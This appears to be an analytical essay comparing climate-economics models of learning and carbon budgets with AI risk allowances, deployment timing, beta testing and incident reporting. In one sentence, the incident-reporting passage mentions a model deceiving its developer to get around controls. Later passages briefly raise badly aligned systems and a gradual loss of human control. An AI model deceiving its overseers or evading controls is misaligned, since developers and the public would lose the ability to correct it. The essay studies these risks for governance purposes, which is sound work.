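Some results carry over easily from climate to AI. Discounting favours later abatement, so a developer that cares more about benefits this year than in ten years will use more of its allowance early. The results on learning are harder to transfer. In climate models of learning-by-doing, people gain experience by abating, which also saves part of the carbon budget. In AI, engineers may learn most from running frontier systems, the most capable of their day, and watching how they fail, but running those systems uses up the allowance.

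Herrala, Ekholm and Oliveira (2023), in *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation using influence diagrams*, distinguish decisions that change the probability of an event from decisions that reveal information about it. Servicing a car engine changes the chance that it will break down, while inspecting it only gives the owner more information about that chance. Running a frontier AI system does both, because it adds to the probability of a catastrophe and produces information about how to prevent one.

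### Four ways to learn about AI safety

Practising safety measures is the closest AI equivalent of learning-by-doing in the climate models. A team that tests and monitors every system before release will probably get faster and better at it, and the work itself avoids risk. This favours spending less of the allowance early than would be best if the same improvement came from research.

But safety measures can also hide the problem they treat. In *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, Kelly, Heutel and colleagues studied a planner who can cool the planet artificially but is unsure how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Cooling brings the change in temperature closer to zero, where random weather obscures it, so the planner learns more slowly. Some cooling is still worthwhile. A filter that blocks an AI system's harmful outputs could have a similar effect if its operators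 see only what gets through. They can avoid part of the problem by recording what the filter blocks, but the climate planner has no equivalent option.

Research means improving safety without running the risky system at scale, for example by studying smaller models. In the climate models, research favours later abatement, which under a fixed budget means emitting more now. We cannot assume the same for AI, because the effect depends on how much demand there is for AI work. Suppose research halves the risk of each hour of an AI agent's work. A developer that needs a fixed number of hours will then use less of its allowance later, so it can use more today. But if the developer could profitably run the agent for twice as many hours, each unit of allowance will be worth more later, and it has a reason to save. Climate models are closer to the first case, because clean energy replaces fossil energy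 and the economy needs only so much energy. Demand for AI work may be much less limited.

If better safety methods arrive without any effort by the developer, waiting has the same effect on timing as research. Waiting may also bring news about how large the danger is. *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (2019) argues that people should postpone irreversible decisions when the uncertainty resolves by itself, but that there is a trade-off when acting speeds up the learning. Incurring risk is irreversible because a developer cannot take back a gamble. The possibility of news is therefore a reason to keep more of the allowance for later, provided that someone else is producing the news.

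Risky operation is the only one of the four activities in which we learn by using up the allowance, so it is the main argument for using more of the allowance early. The counterpart in climate economics is emitting carbon to learn how harmful emissions are.

### Learning by emitting

David Kelly and Charles Kolstad modelled this in a chapter of the proceedings that Nakicenovic and colleagues edited. Their planner does not know how much warming a given rise in greenhouse gases causes and has to infer it from temperature records, which random weather makes noisy. Each observation reduces the uncertainty according to

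$$\frac{1}{V_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{V_t}+\frac{X_t^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $V_t$ is the variance of the planner's estimate, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weather, and $X_t$ is the logarithm of the greenhouse gas concentration relative to its pre-industrial level. Because $X_t$ is squared, a concentration 50 percent above the pre-industrial level yields about 18 times as much information per observation as one 10 percent above it. Strict limits on emissions therefore slow learning, and uncontrolled emissions speed it up.

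Even so, the planner learned slowly. It started from a middle estimate of the climate's sensitivity and needed 93 years on average to reject that estimate with 95 percent confidence if the true sensitivity was high, and 163 years if the true sensitivity was low. Most earlier studies had assumed that 20 to 60 years would be enough. Kelly and Kolstad (1999) later estimated about 90 years in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*.

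Ruling out the worst cases can take much less time. In *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013), the planner expects to need only about 17 years to reject very high sensitivities at the 0.1 percent level, because each year of moderate warming makes them less likely. Uncertainty lowers the planner's initial emissions by 38 percent if it cannot learn, but by only 19 percent if it can, since it then expects to have time to correct a mistake. An AI developer could reason the same way only if dangerous systems behaved differently from safe ones in everyday use, early enough for the developer to respond.

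A planner can learn whether emissions cause warming by emitting less as well as by emitting more. In *Optimal learning on climate change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015) considered a planner who doubts that emissions cause warming at all. Suppose that at current emissions, expected warming over the next period is 0.2°C under both the human and the natural explanation. If emissions halve, it is 0.1°C under the human explanation and still 0.2°C under the natural one. If emissions rise by half, it is 0.3°C under the human explanation and 0.2°C under the natural one. The two experiments are equally informative, but the planner should prefer the cut, because it can emit more later if emissions turn out to be harmless but cannot remove what it has already emitted if they turn out to be harmful.

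They point to acid rain as a precedent. In the 1960s, people disputed whether industry was making Norwegian lakes and streams acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions anyway, acidity fell after several years, and little doubt remained about the cause.

An AI developer could similarly withdraw some of its systems and see whether incidents become rarer. This would help it learn about harms that already occur. It would learn much less about more capable systems that nobody has run yet, and the argument for learning by operating is strongest for those systems.

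### Experiments with delayed results

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) is about going beyond what anyone has tried. In its model, a planner controls a quantity such as cumulative emissions, and a catastrophe becomes inevitable once that quantity passes an unknown threshold. The catastrophe strikes only after a random delay, and the planner cannot observe when the threshold is crossed, so past experiments may already have set off a disaster that has not yet happened. Liski and Salanié call the probability of this the "legacy of the past".

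The legacy falls as time passes without a catastrophe. Suppose deploying a new kind of system has a 10 percent chance of setting off a disaster, and such disasters take five years on average to appear. If nothing has happened after five years, the probability that a disaster is still on its way is about 4 percent, and after ten years it is about 1.5 percent. A developer that expands every year never gets this reassurance, because new experiments add to the legacy before the results of the old ones are known.

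The planner's best response to a high legacy depends on whether cutting emissions would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner may cut them sharply, wait for the legacy to fade, and then return to the previous level. With a carbon budget, this can mean leaving the budget untouched at first and using it later. If cutting emissions would help little, a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious, because the planner wants to enjoy the benefits while they last. In the carbon-budget version, a planner whose legacy is above a critical level keeps emitting at the maximum rate, even though this makes the catastrophe certain.

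A risk allowance rules out that second response. Risk that a developer has already set in motion counts against the allowance, so the more of it there is, the less remains for later. Even without an allowance, the first response fits AI better if a pause would limit the damage. For example, a hidden flaw in an AI system would do less harm if fewer hospitals and banks depended on the system when the flaw took effect.

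The model also shows how little a developer learns from survival alone. The planner's only evidence is that the catastrophe has not happened, which reveals little when catastrophes are unlikely. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its system has a 1 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After ten years without one, the probability of the more dangerous case falls only from 50 to 48 percent. If developers learn much about safety from operating their systems, they must learn most of it from smaller failures and near misses.

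### Dividing one percentage point of risk

A small example shows how much the source of learning can matter. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk of any real system. A developer has one percentage point of risk to divide between two periods, and uses $r_1$ of it in the first and $r_2=1-r_1$ in the second. Activity that uses risk $r$ is worth

$$\sqrt{s\,r}$$

where $s$ measures safety and equals 1 in the first period. If $s$ rises to 4, the developer can do the same amount for a quarter of the risk, or twice as much for the same risk. It counts benefits in both periods equally.

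Without learning, the developer splits the allowance evenly. The other cases differ in what determines safety in the second period, $s_2$. The formulas are set so that an even split gives $s_2=4$ in every case, and the cost of research is not included. The last column replaces $\sqrt{s\,r}$ with a constant minus $1/(s\,r)$, so that benefits level off quickly and a safer system mainly lets the developer do the same work with less risk.

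| What improves safety | Safety in the second period | First-period share of the allowance | Share if benefits level off quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Research | $4$ | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Operation | $1+6r_1$ | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Operation, with diminishing returns | $1+4.24\sqrt{r_1}$ | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Restraint | $1+6(1-r_1)$ | 0.04 | 0.59 |

In the main case, research makes the allowance four times as productive later, so the developer saves most of it. If the developer learns from restraint, as it might by practising safety measures in the first period, saving the allowance also makes the second period safer, so the developer uses almost none of it at first.

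Suppose the lessons come from operation and the developer starts from an even split of risk. Moving a little risk into the first period gains 0.71 per unit from extra activity now and 1.06 from the lessons, but loses 1.41 from activity given up later. The gains total 1.77, more than the loss, so the developer front-loads slightly. If the lessons have diminishing returns, those from the last bit of risk are worth only 0.53. The gains then total 1.24, less than the loss, and the developer no longer front-loads.

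The shape of the learning curve therefore matters as much as the fact that developers learn from operation. If a small trial reveals most of a system's faults, returns diminish quickly and the developer can stop early. But some dangers may show up only at scale, as in Kelly and Kolstad's model, where information rises with the square of the signal. If safety in the second period is $1+12r_1^2$, the first-period share rises to 0.70.

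Learning from operation can favour using less of the allowance early, even without diminishing returns. If this learning is weak and proportional to $r_1$, it brings risk forward only when the developer would otherwise have used less than two-thirds of its allowance in the first period. A developer that counts later benefits at half their value would use 0.80 of its allowance in the first period without learning, but 0.68 with learning at the rate in the table. It would already learn a lot early, so learning mainly gives it a reason to save more of the allowance for when systems are safer. Similarly, in the climate example, practice brought abatement forward only if the plan left enough abatement for later.

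The last column reverses the effect of research, which now favours front-loading, as in the climate models. In both columns, though, the developer uses least at first when the lessons come from restraint, more when they come from research, and most when they come from operation without diminishing returns. This order is more reliable than any comparison with an even split because, for a given level of later safety, the cases differ only in whether using the allowance early adds to the lessons or takes away from them.

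In the main case, a developer that holds back because it believes it learns from restraint, when it actually learns from operation, loses 39 percent of the value it could have had. A developer that makes the opposite mistake loses 27 percent. But if the developer learns from operation and simply splits the allowance evenly, it loses less than 1 percent compared with the best plan. Front-loading therefore gains little over an even split even where it is the right choice, at least with these numbers.

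### What the example assumes

The developer in the example knows how much risk it is using, but a real developer has only a rough estimate. If the true risk is ten times the estimate, a developer that thinks it has used just over a tenth of its allowance has already used all of it. Front-loading makes this worse, since the developer uses most of the allowance when its estimates are poorest.

Climate economists have studied a related problem, in which emissions are known but the size of the remaining budget is not. Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2024), in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, found that uncertainty about the climate, combined with the cost of changing quickly, makes the cheapest plan invest more aggressively in cutting emissions. They trace this to the chance of very high carbon prices when planners learn the remaining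 budget late. Similarly, an AI developer could keep part of its allowance in reserve until risk estimates improve. It could also count each activity at its highest plausible risk. This would guard against exceeding the limit, but the developer would give up useful work if the true risk were much lower.

The example also ignores the possibility that a catastrophe in the first period ends everything, including the learning. This hardly matters with an allowance of one percentage point, because the second period is at least 99 percent likely to arrive. When learning comes from operation, the first-period share stays at 0.57. With a cumulative hazard of 0.3, or about a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, that share falls to 0.51. The total risk is the same on any schedule, but an early catastrophe also destroys the benefits of the second period.

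A risk allowance that resets after every safe year limits the yearly risk but not the total. A developer that survives the first period might argue that it should have a full allowance again because the risk it took did no harm. But if catastrophes take years to appear, survival is poor evidence that earlier risks are over.

The developer in the example has the allowance to itself. But if society sets one limit for all developers, one company can use whatever another saves. In the main case with research, a developer that expects its rivals to take three-quarters of anything it leaves will use 0.50 of the allowance at first instead of 0.20, even though everyone would gain from waiting for safer systems. This expectation has the same effect on its schedule as caring less about the future.

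Who bears the damage matters too. Liski and Salanié mention two models of rivals who face a common threshold. In Chen's (2020), crossing it harms only the firm that does so, while in Diekert's (2017), it harms everyone. An AI catastrophe would be closer to Diekert's case, so a developer weighing only its own losses would take too much risk.

Shared knowledge weakens this pressure to hurry. If lessons from one company's systems soon reach its competitors, each company would prefer that the others run the risky experiments, much as battery makers had too little reason to pay for experience that mostly benefited carmakers and their customers. A developer may then use less of the allowance to learn, but still use more of it to beat its rivals.

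A regulator could give each developer its own share of the allowance and let it save what it does not use, as some emissions trading schemes do with permits. Developers would then not have to rush to use the allowance before their rivals did. But the regulator would have to measure how much risk each developer had used, and a developer that underestimated its own risk would in effect take from the others' shares.

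## Learning about AI harm from use or from waiting

In 2023, a group of public figures signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Whether a pause makes sense depends partly on how people find out that a technology is harmful, and economists have built models of AI around that question. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the evidence arrives as time passes, which favours slow adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that it comes from using the technology, which often favours faster adoption. (This is Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, not Gan, who wrote on risk ceilings.)

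### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody has noticed. If it does, they are discovered at a random date, in an event Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. From then on, sectors using the technology suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools that rely on chatbots may be unable to give them up even once it is clear that students are learning less.

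A planner who sees no disaster gradually becomes more confident that there will not be one. In the numerical example, the planner starts with a 20 percent probability that the technology is harmful, and harm takes 20 years on average to come to light. The chance of a disaster in the coming year is therefore 1 percent at the start, and it falls with every year without one.

The planner should use the new technology in sector $i$ when

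$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(d_i-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is one year's gain from the new technology, which produces $Q_N$ where the old one produces $Q_O$. On the right side, $\mu$ is the probability that the technology is harmful, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which harm becomes apparent if the technology is harmful, and $\eta$ is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the permanent loss to a stuck sector, which is the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. Here $d_i$ is damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the two technologies. Waiting a year gives up only that year's gain, while getting stuck is permanent, so even a small chance of disaster can justify delay.

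The table shows the best path in the example, where the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back.

| Years without a disaster | Chance of disaster in the next year | Sectors using the technology if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using it if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66% | none | under 1% |
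| 20 | 0.42% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.26% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.16% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.10% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 0.06% | all | all |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, and the sectors with the least to lose adopt first. The faster-growing technology gets its first users about nine years sooner, but after two decades it spreads more slowly. Its damage would also grow faster. For the same current output, the present value of that damage is seven times as large at 3.8 percent growth as at 2.6 percent. Most of the technology's benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little.

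This result reverses in sectors where damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Using the technology in those sectors would eventually be worthwhile even after a disaster, so faster growth is a reason to adopt more of it.

Companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider companies that bear the square root of the damage, so damage equal to four times their output costs them only twice their output. At the lower growth rate, these companies finish adopting about 13 years too soon. A regulator could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

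The delay comes only partly from learning. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so sectors lose nothing by waiting at first. If it were more than 25 percent better from the beginning, some sectors would adopt it immediately.

The model also assumes that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, and leave that possibility to future work.

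### Learning from use

In Gans's model, learning depends on adoption. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods, from not at all (0) to everywhere (1). Using it everywhere brings a benefit $b$ per period and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability $\mu$ and discounts second-period values by a factor $\delta$. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability $x_1$, the level of use in that period.

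Finding no harm is weak evidence of safety when use is limited. If the planner starts with a probability of harm of $\mu=0.4$ and uses AI at half the possible scale, a first period without bad news lowers that probability to 0.25.

Suppose that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. The best choice is then to use it everywhere or not at all, and using it everywhere is worth

$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b$$

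The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. Full use reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, so the planner continues only if it is harmless, which has probability $1-\mu$. The expression is positive as long as $\mu$ is below

$$\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}$$

With $b=1$, $d=3$ and $\delta=0.9$, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of 0.49. Without learning, the limit would be $b/d$, or 0.33. At $\mu=0.4$, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the planner's objective and would raise the 0.49 limit to 0.90.)

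The calculation changes if the planner has to keep whatever it adopts. Compared with adopting AI everywhere in the second period regardless of the evidence, the information from first-period use is worth

$$\delta\mu(d-b)\,x_1(1-x_1)$$

Using AI more makes the planner more likely to detect harm, but leaves less further adoption to hold back when that happens. If the planner has already adopted AI everywhere, a warning is certain but useless, because no adoption is left to hold back. Similarly, in the climate models, practice is most valuable when much of the abatement is still to come.

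Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which evidence of harm arrives with a fixed probability however much people use AI. This is his version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how learning affects first-period adoption in his model. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning, because $\mu$ is below $b/d$, and a pessimist is one who would not.

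| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, can be faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

These entries show the return to slightly more early use, which can change without changing the decision. The next table gives the best level of first-period use with the same numbers as before, assuming that a laboratory has an even chance of detecting harm.

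| Probability that AI is harmful | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From use, reversible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From use, irreversible | 1 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| In the laboratory, reversible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the laboratory, irreversible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The source of learning matters only for moderately worried planners. At 0.15, AI is attractive enough to adopt everywhere immediately, and at 0.60 it is too dangerous to try. In between, the choice depends heavily on whether AI can be withdrawn. At 0.45, a planner who can withdraw it should use it everywhere to find out whether it is harmful, but one who cannot should not start.

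When adoption is irreversible, learning from use speeds up pessimists only in a narrow range, from 0.33 to about 0.375. (The draft's formula puts the upper end at 0.42, but by its own objective adoption already makes a loss at 0.40.)

The laboratory rows explain why the two papers reach different conclusions about delay. When adoption is irreversible and evidence will arrive anyway, an optimist at 0.30 does better to wait for it. But a pause helps learning only if somebody learns something during it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, which published Gans's article, makes this point against calls for a pause. Laboratories may also miss harms that depend on how people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test but changes behaviour once many people use it.

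In a later commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments that would reveal harm while society can still limit it. His model gives little support to this advice, because in it a trial at 10 percent of full scale has only a 10 percent chance of detecting harm. Small trials become much more attractive if early users reveal more than later ones.

### Testing before release

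Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make that assumption. Their developer can release a system to a limited group, a practice known as beta testing, before deciding whether to release it to everyone. With $n$ testers, the chance of learning something is

$$\left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{a}\qquad\text{with}\qquad a<1$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of testers that makes a result certain. If $a$ is one half, a quarter of that number already gives an even chance. The number $\kappa$ may itself be a tiny fraction of the population.

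Testing greatly changes what the planner should do in Gans's example. Suppose a trial with 1 percent of users reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. If the probability of harm is 0.60, Gans's planner would not start without a trial, but the trial has an expected loss of 0.008 and an expected later gain of 0.36. If adoption is reversible, the planner should run the trial at any probability between 0.33 and 0.98 and release the system to everyone immediately at any probability below 0.33. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where the planner should release the system fully when the expected harm is smaller than the benefit and test it when the expected harm is larger.

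The trial would be worthwhile up to 0.96 even if its participants could never give up the system, because the planner could still keep it from the other 99 percent. Guerreiro and colleagues instead model irreversible release by removing the second period, so testing has no value and the regulator allows only the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. This suits a release that nobody can contain, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that define it) for anyone to download, but is less suitable for a trial with a few known participants.

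Their model also allows for harm that takes time to appear. Short-run effects can differ from long-run effects, and some uncertainty remains after testing. A developer may therefore withdraw a system that did fairly well in the test if it could still turn out to be very harmful.

Unregulated developers test on too many people and release too readily, because they bear only part of the harm and tend to be optimistic about it. Making them pay for the harm they cause does not solve the problem, since an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. A tax based on expected harm would have to account for each developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a two-stage rule. The regulator first permits full release or limits the number of testers, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release.

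They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real case. In April 2026, the company restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Limited testing is a compromise between that approach and a pause, since it produces evidence from real use while keeping most people out of the experiment.

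*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can expand a technology but cannot shrink it, and that learns both from expanding its use and from waiting. Some side effects may appear only after the technology has been in wide use for years, so neither a quick rollout nor a long wait at small scale would reveal them.

In this model, the policy with the best worst case is a limit on how fast the company may expand, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator does not need to know how the company learns. If the company chooses to expand more slowly than the limit, it keeps open the option of stopping, which also benefits society.

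### When harm gives warning

All of these models are mainly about finding out whether AI is harmful, whereas the climate models of learning-by-doing, and most of the ways of learning about AI safety described earlier, are about making an activity cheaper or safer. Gans points out that uncertainty about how harmful a technology is differs from uncertainty about how productive safety research will be. In his main model, a harmful AI system stays harmful, and the planner can only stop using it or accept the harm.

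The difference affects how a developer should account for its risk allowance. Suppose a developer has run a system for ten months at an estimated hazard of 0.001 a month, and has therefore counted 0.01 against its allowance. If it discovers that the hazard was only 0.0002 all along, assessors can recount the ten months and return 0.008 to the allowance. If a new safeguard instead lowers the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0002, the full 0.01 still counts, but each later month uses less of the allowance. Evidence that AI is less dangerous than people feared can therefore restore part of the allowance, while better safety methods let the developer run the system for longer on what remains.

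Koh and Sanguanmoo show how a model could include both. In an extension, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but less readily at large scale, because harm from widespread technology is harder to fix. Waiting then gives people time to work on safety as well as to learn about the danger. Their result about speed limits still holds.

Gans mainly considers ordinary harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The case for learning by using AI everywhere is much weaker when the possible damage is catastrophic. If damage is 300 times the benefit instead of three times, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 0.33 percent without learning and 0.63 percent with it. Learning nearly doubles the limit, but the planner must still be more than 99 percent sure that AI is harmless before starting.

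The planner must also discover any harm in time. Gans assumes that full use in the first period always reveals harm before the second. If full use revealed harm only half the time, the limit in the original example would fall from 0.49 to 0.40. If it never revealed harm, the limit would fall to 0.33, the same as without learning. Learning from use therefore justifies taking more risk early only if warning signs appear before the damage becomes irreversible and someone can still act on them.

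There is reason to expect some warnings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several barriers between a dangerous capability and irreversible harm. A badly aligned system may lack the permissions it would need, its operators may contain a serious failure, and enough people and knowledge may survive even a widespread catastrophe for society to recover. People can learn from near misses, in which a failure gets past one barrier but not the next.

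But according to the same work, humanity could lose control gradually and permanently without any single catastrophe. A planner who treats every year without a catastrophe as evidence of safety, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, would then become more confident while the situation got worse.

Current rules are poorly suited to collecting reports of near misses. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without such harm.

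A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never find out what that person did next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* argues for raising the alarm before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Nuclear regulation already works more like this. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the US nuclear regulator requires reports of many events that could lead to large-scale harm, even if they came nowhere near causing it.

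People may also disagree about what a warning means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that evidence of AI risk convinces some people but not others, and treats it as an open question which incidents would persuade the people in charge. The planner in Gans's model doesn't face this problem, because a signal of harm is always correct and the planner always acts on it.

Competition could prevent a response even if everyone agreed about the evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms every developer equally, whoever causes it. News that a catastrophe would be worse than expected makes winning and losing less attractive by the same amount, so developers have as much reason as before to try to get ahead. The news may even speed up the race if each developer believes its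 own system is safer than its rivals'. A warning changes behaviour in this model only if it changes the rewards, for example by leading governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

An enforced risk allowance could have a similar effect. If a developer learns from an incident that it has underestimated its risk, it has less of the allowance left than it thought, so it has to slow down or make its system safer, even if its rivals do not.

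## Whether AI safety knowledge requires frontier systems

Whether a developer should use much of its risk allowance early depends partly on what safety researchers can learn from weaker systems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that they can learn something but will progress fastest once they can study the system they are worried about. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though Bostrom deliberately leaves the term undefined.

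### Progress before and after AGI

Before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, but they can test only so much because they don't know which algorithms will matter. Once they have a capable system, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures while raising its capability slowly, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

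The table shows one of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The scenario starts with a 50 percent chance that a launch, meaning full deployment, would kill everyone.

| Stage | Length | Fall in risk per year | Fall over the stage | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% | 23% | 39% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% | 27% |
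| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5% | 23% | 16% |
| Later | no limit | 2% | – | – |

Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them. If they are right, less than four months with the finished system lowers the risk by a larger proportion than the five years before it. In that case, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years, until both fast stages are over, and then launch. Waiting longer would still reduce the risk, but too slowly to make up for the people who would die of other causes in the meantime. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months, and with 1 percent there is no reason to pause.

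In this scenario, a planner who could also shorten the first stage would skip it. The launch would come 1.3 years from now instead of 6.3, but the risk would be 26 percent instead of 20, because researchers would reach AGI without five years of work on weaker systems. The planner would accept the higher risk because people would get the benefits five years earlier and fewer would die before then. If the initial risk were 80 percent, the planner would use all five years.

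Bostrom's planner also has no risk allowance. A developer with a risk limit of 10 percent could not launch at 20 percent risk, and on the same schedule would have to wait about 28 years after building the system. The short pause is best only for someone willing to accept the risk that remains when it ends.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an earlier launch

Bostrom's simpler model has a single, constant rate of safety progress. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people longer expected lives than never launching it, if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

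If the planner can also choose when to launch, the best time is when

$$\lambda P+m_1=m_0(1-P)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a launch would cause a catastrophe and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which safety work lowers it. The yearly death rate is $m_0$ before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ after a successful one (1/1,400). The left side is the gain from waiting a little longer, which consists of the fall in risk and a small allowance for the time people live while they wait. The right side is the cost, the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for $P$ gives the risk at which the planner should stop waiting:

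$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\lambda}$$

The table applies this to an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that the planner launches immediately, even with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. When progress is very fast, the planner waits for a much lower risk but reaches it quickly. The wait is longest, at a little under ten years, when risk falls by about 7 or 8 percent a year.

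The result for slow progress is less reliable than the result for fast progress. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, so gambling on them is less attractive. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the planner then waits 29 years instead of launching immediately if progress is 1 percent a year, and never launches if there is no progress. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the planner again launches immediately in both cases. These changes hardly affect the waits under fast progress.

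### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom values only the lives of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and in the model each of them loses the chance of a very long life, so waiting does a lot of harm. A planner who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would give these deaths much less weight when deciding how long to wait, because they do not threaten the species.

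Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that suits this second planner. In this model, the planner should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard, which is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of going well, and this chance is rising by 2 percentage points a year. The proportional improvement is then 2.5 percent a year, so the planner should keep waiting unless the background hazard is higher.

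Binder's rule is almost the same as the equation above, but it omits the small term for time lived while waiting. With a background hazard of 2.5 percent a year, it gives nearly the same answer as Bostrom's model. But few people would put the yearly risk of extinction from other causes that high. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work lowers the risk of a launch by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait until the launch risk is below 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, this takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years for Bostrom's planner.

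The wait therefore changes by decades depending on whose lives count, and Bostrom does not claim to have settled whose should. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and notes that his earlier paper (2003) found that very long delays could be best for them if the delays made extinction less likely.

People alive today would also disagree about when to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is 13 percent. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch.

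### Moving quickly through dangerous levels

There is also an argument for speed that does not depend on the lives of existing people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that the yearly hazard depends on the level of technology that society has reached. The cumulative hazard is then

$$H=\int\frac{\delta(L)}{v(L)}\,dL$$

where $L$ is the level of technology, $\delta(L)$ is the yearly hazard at that level, and $v(L)$ is the speed at which society moves through it. Moving faster shortens the time spent at each level. If a generation of technology carries a hazard of 0.002 a year, society uses 0.02 of its allowance by staying there for ten years and only 0.01 by leaving after five.

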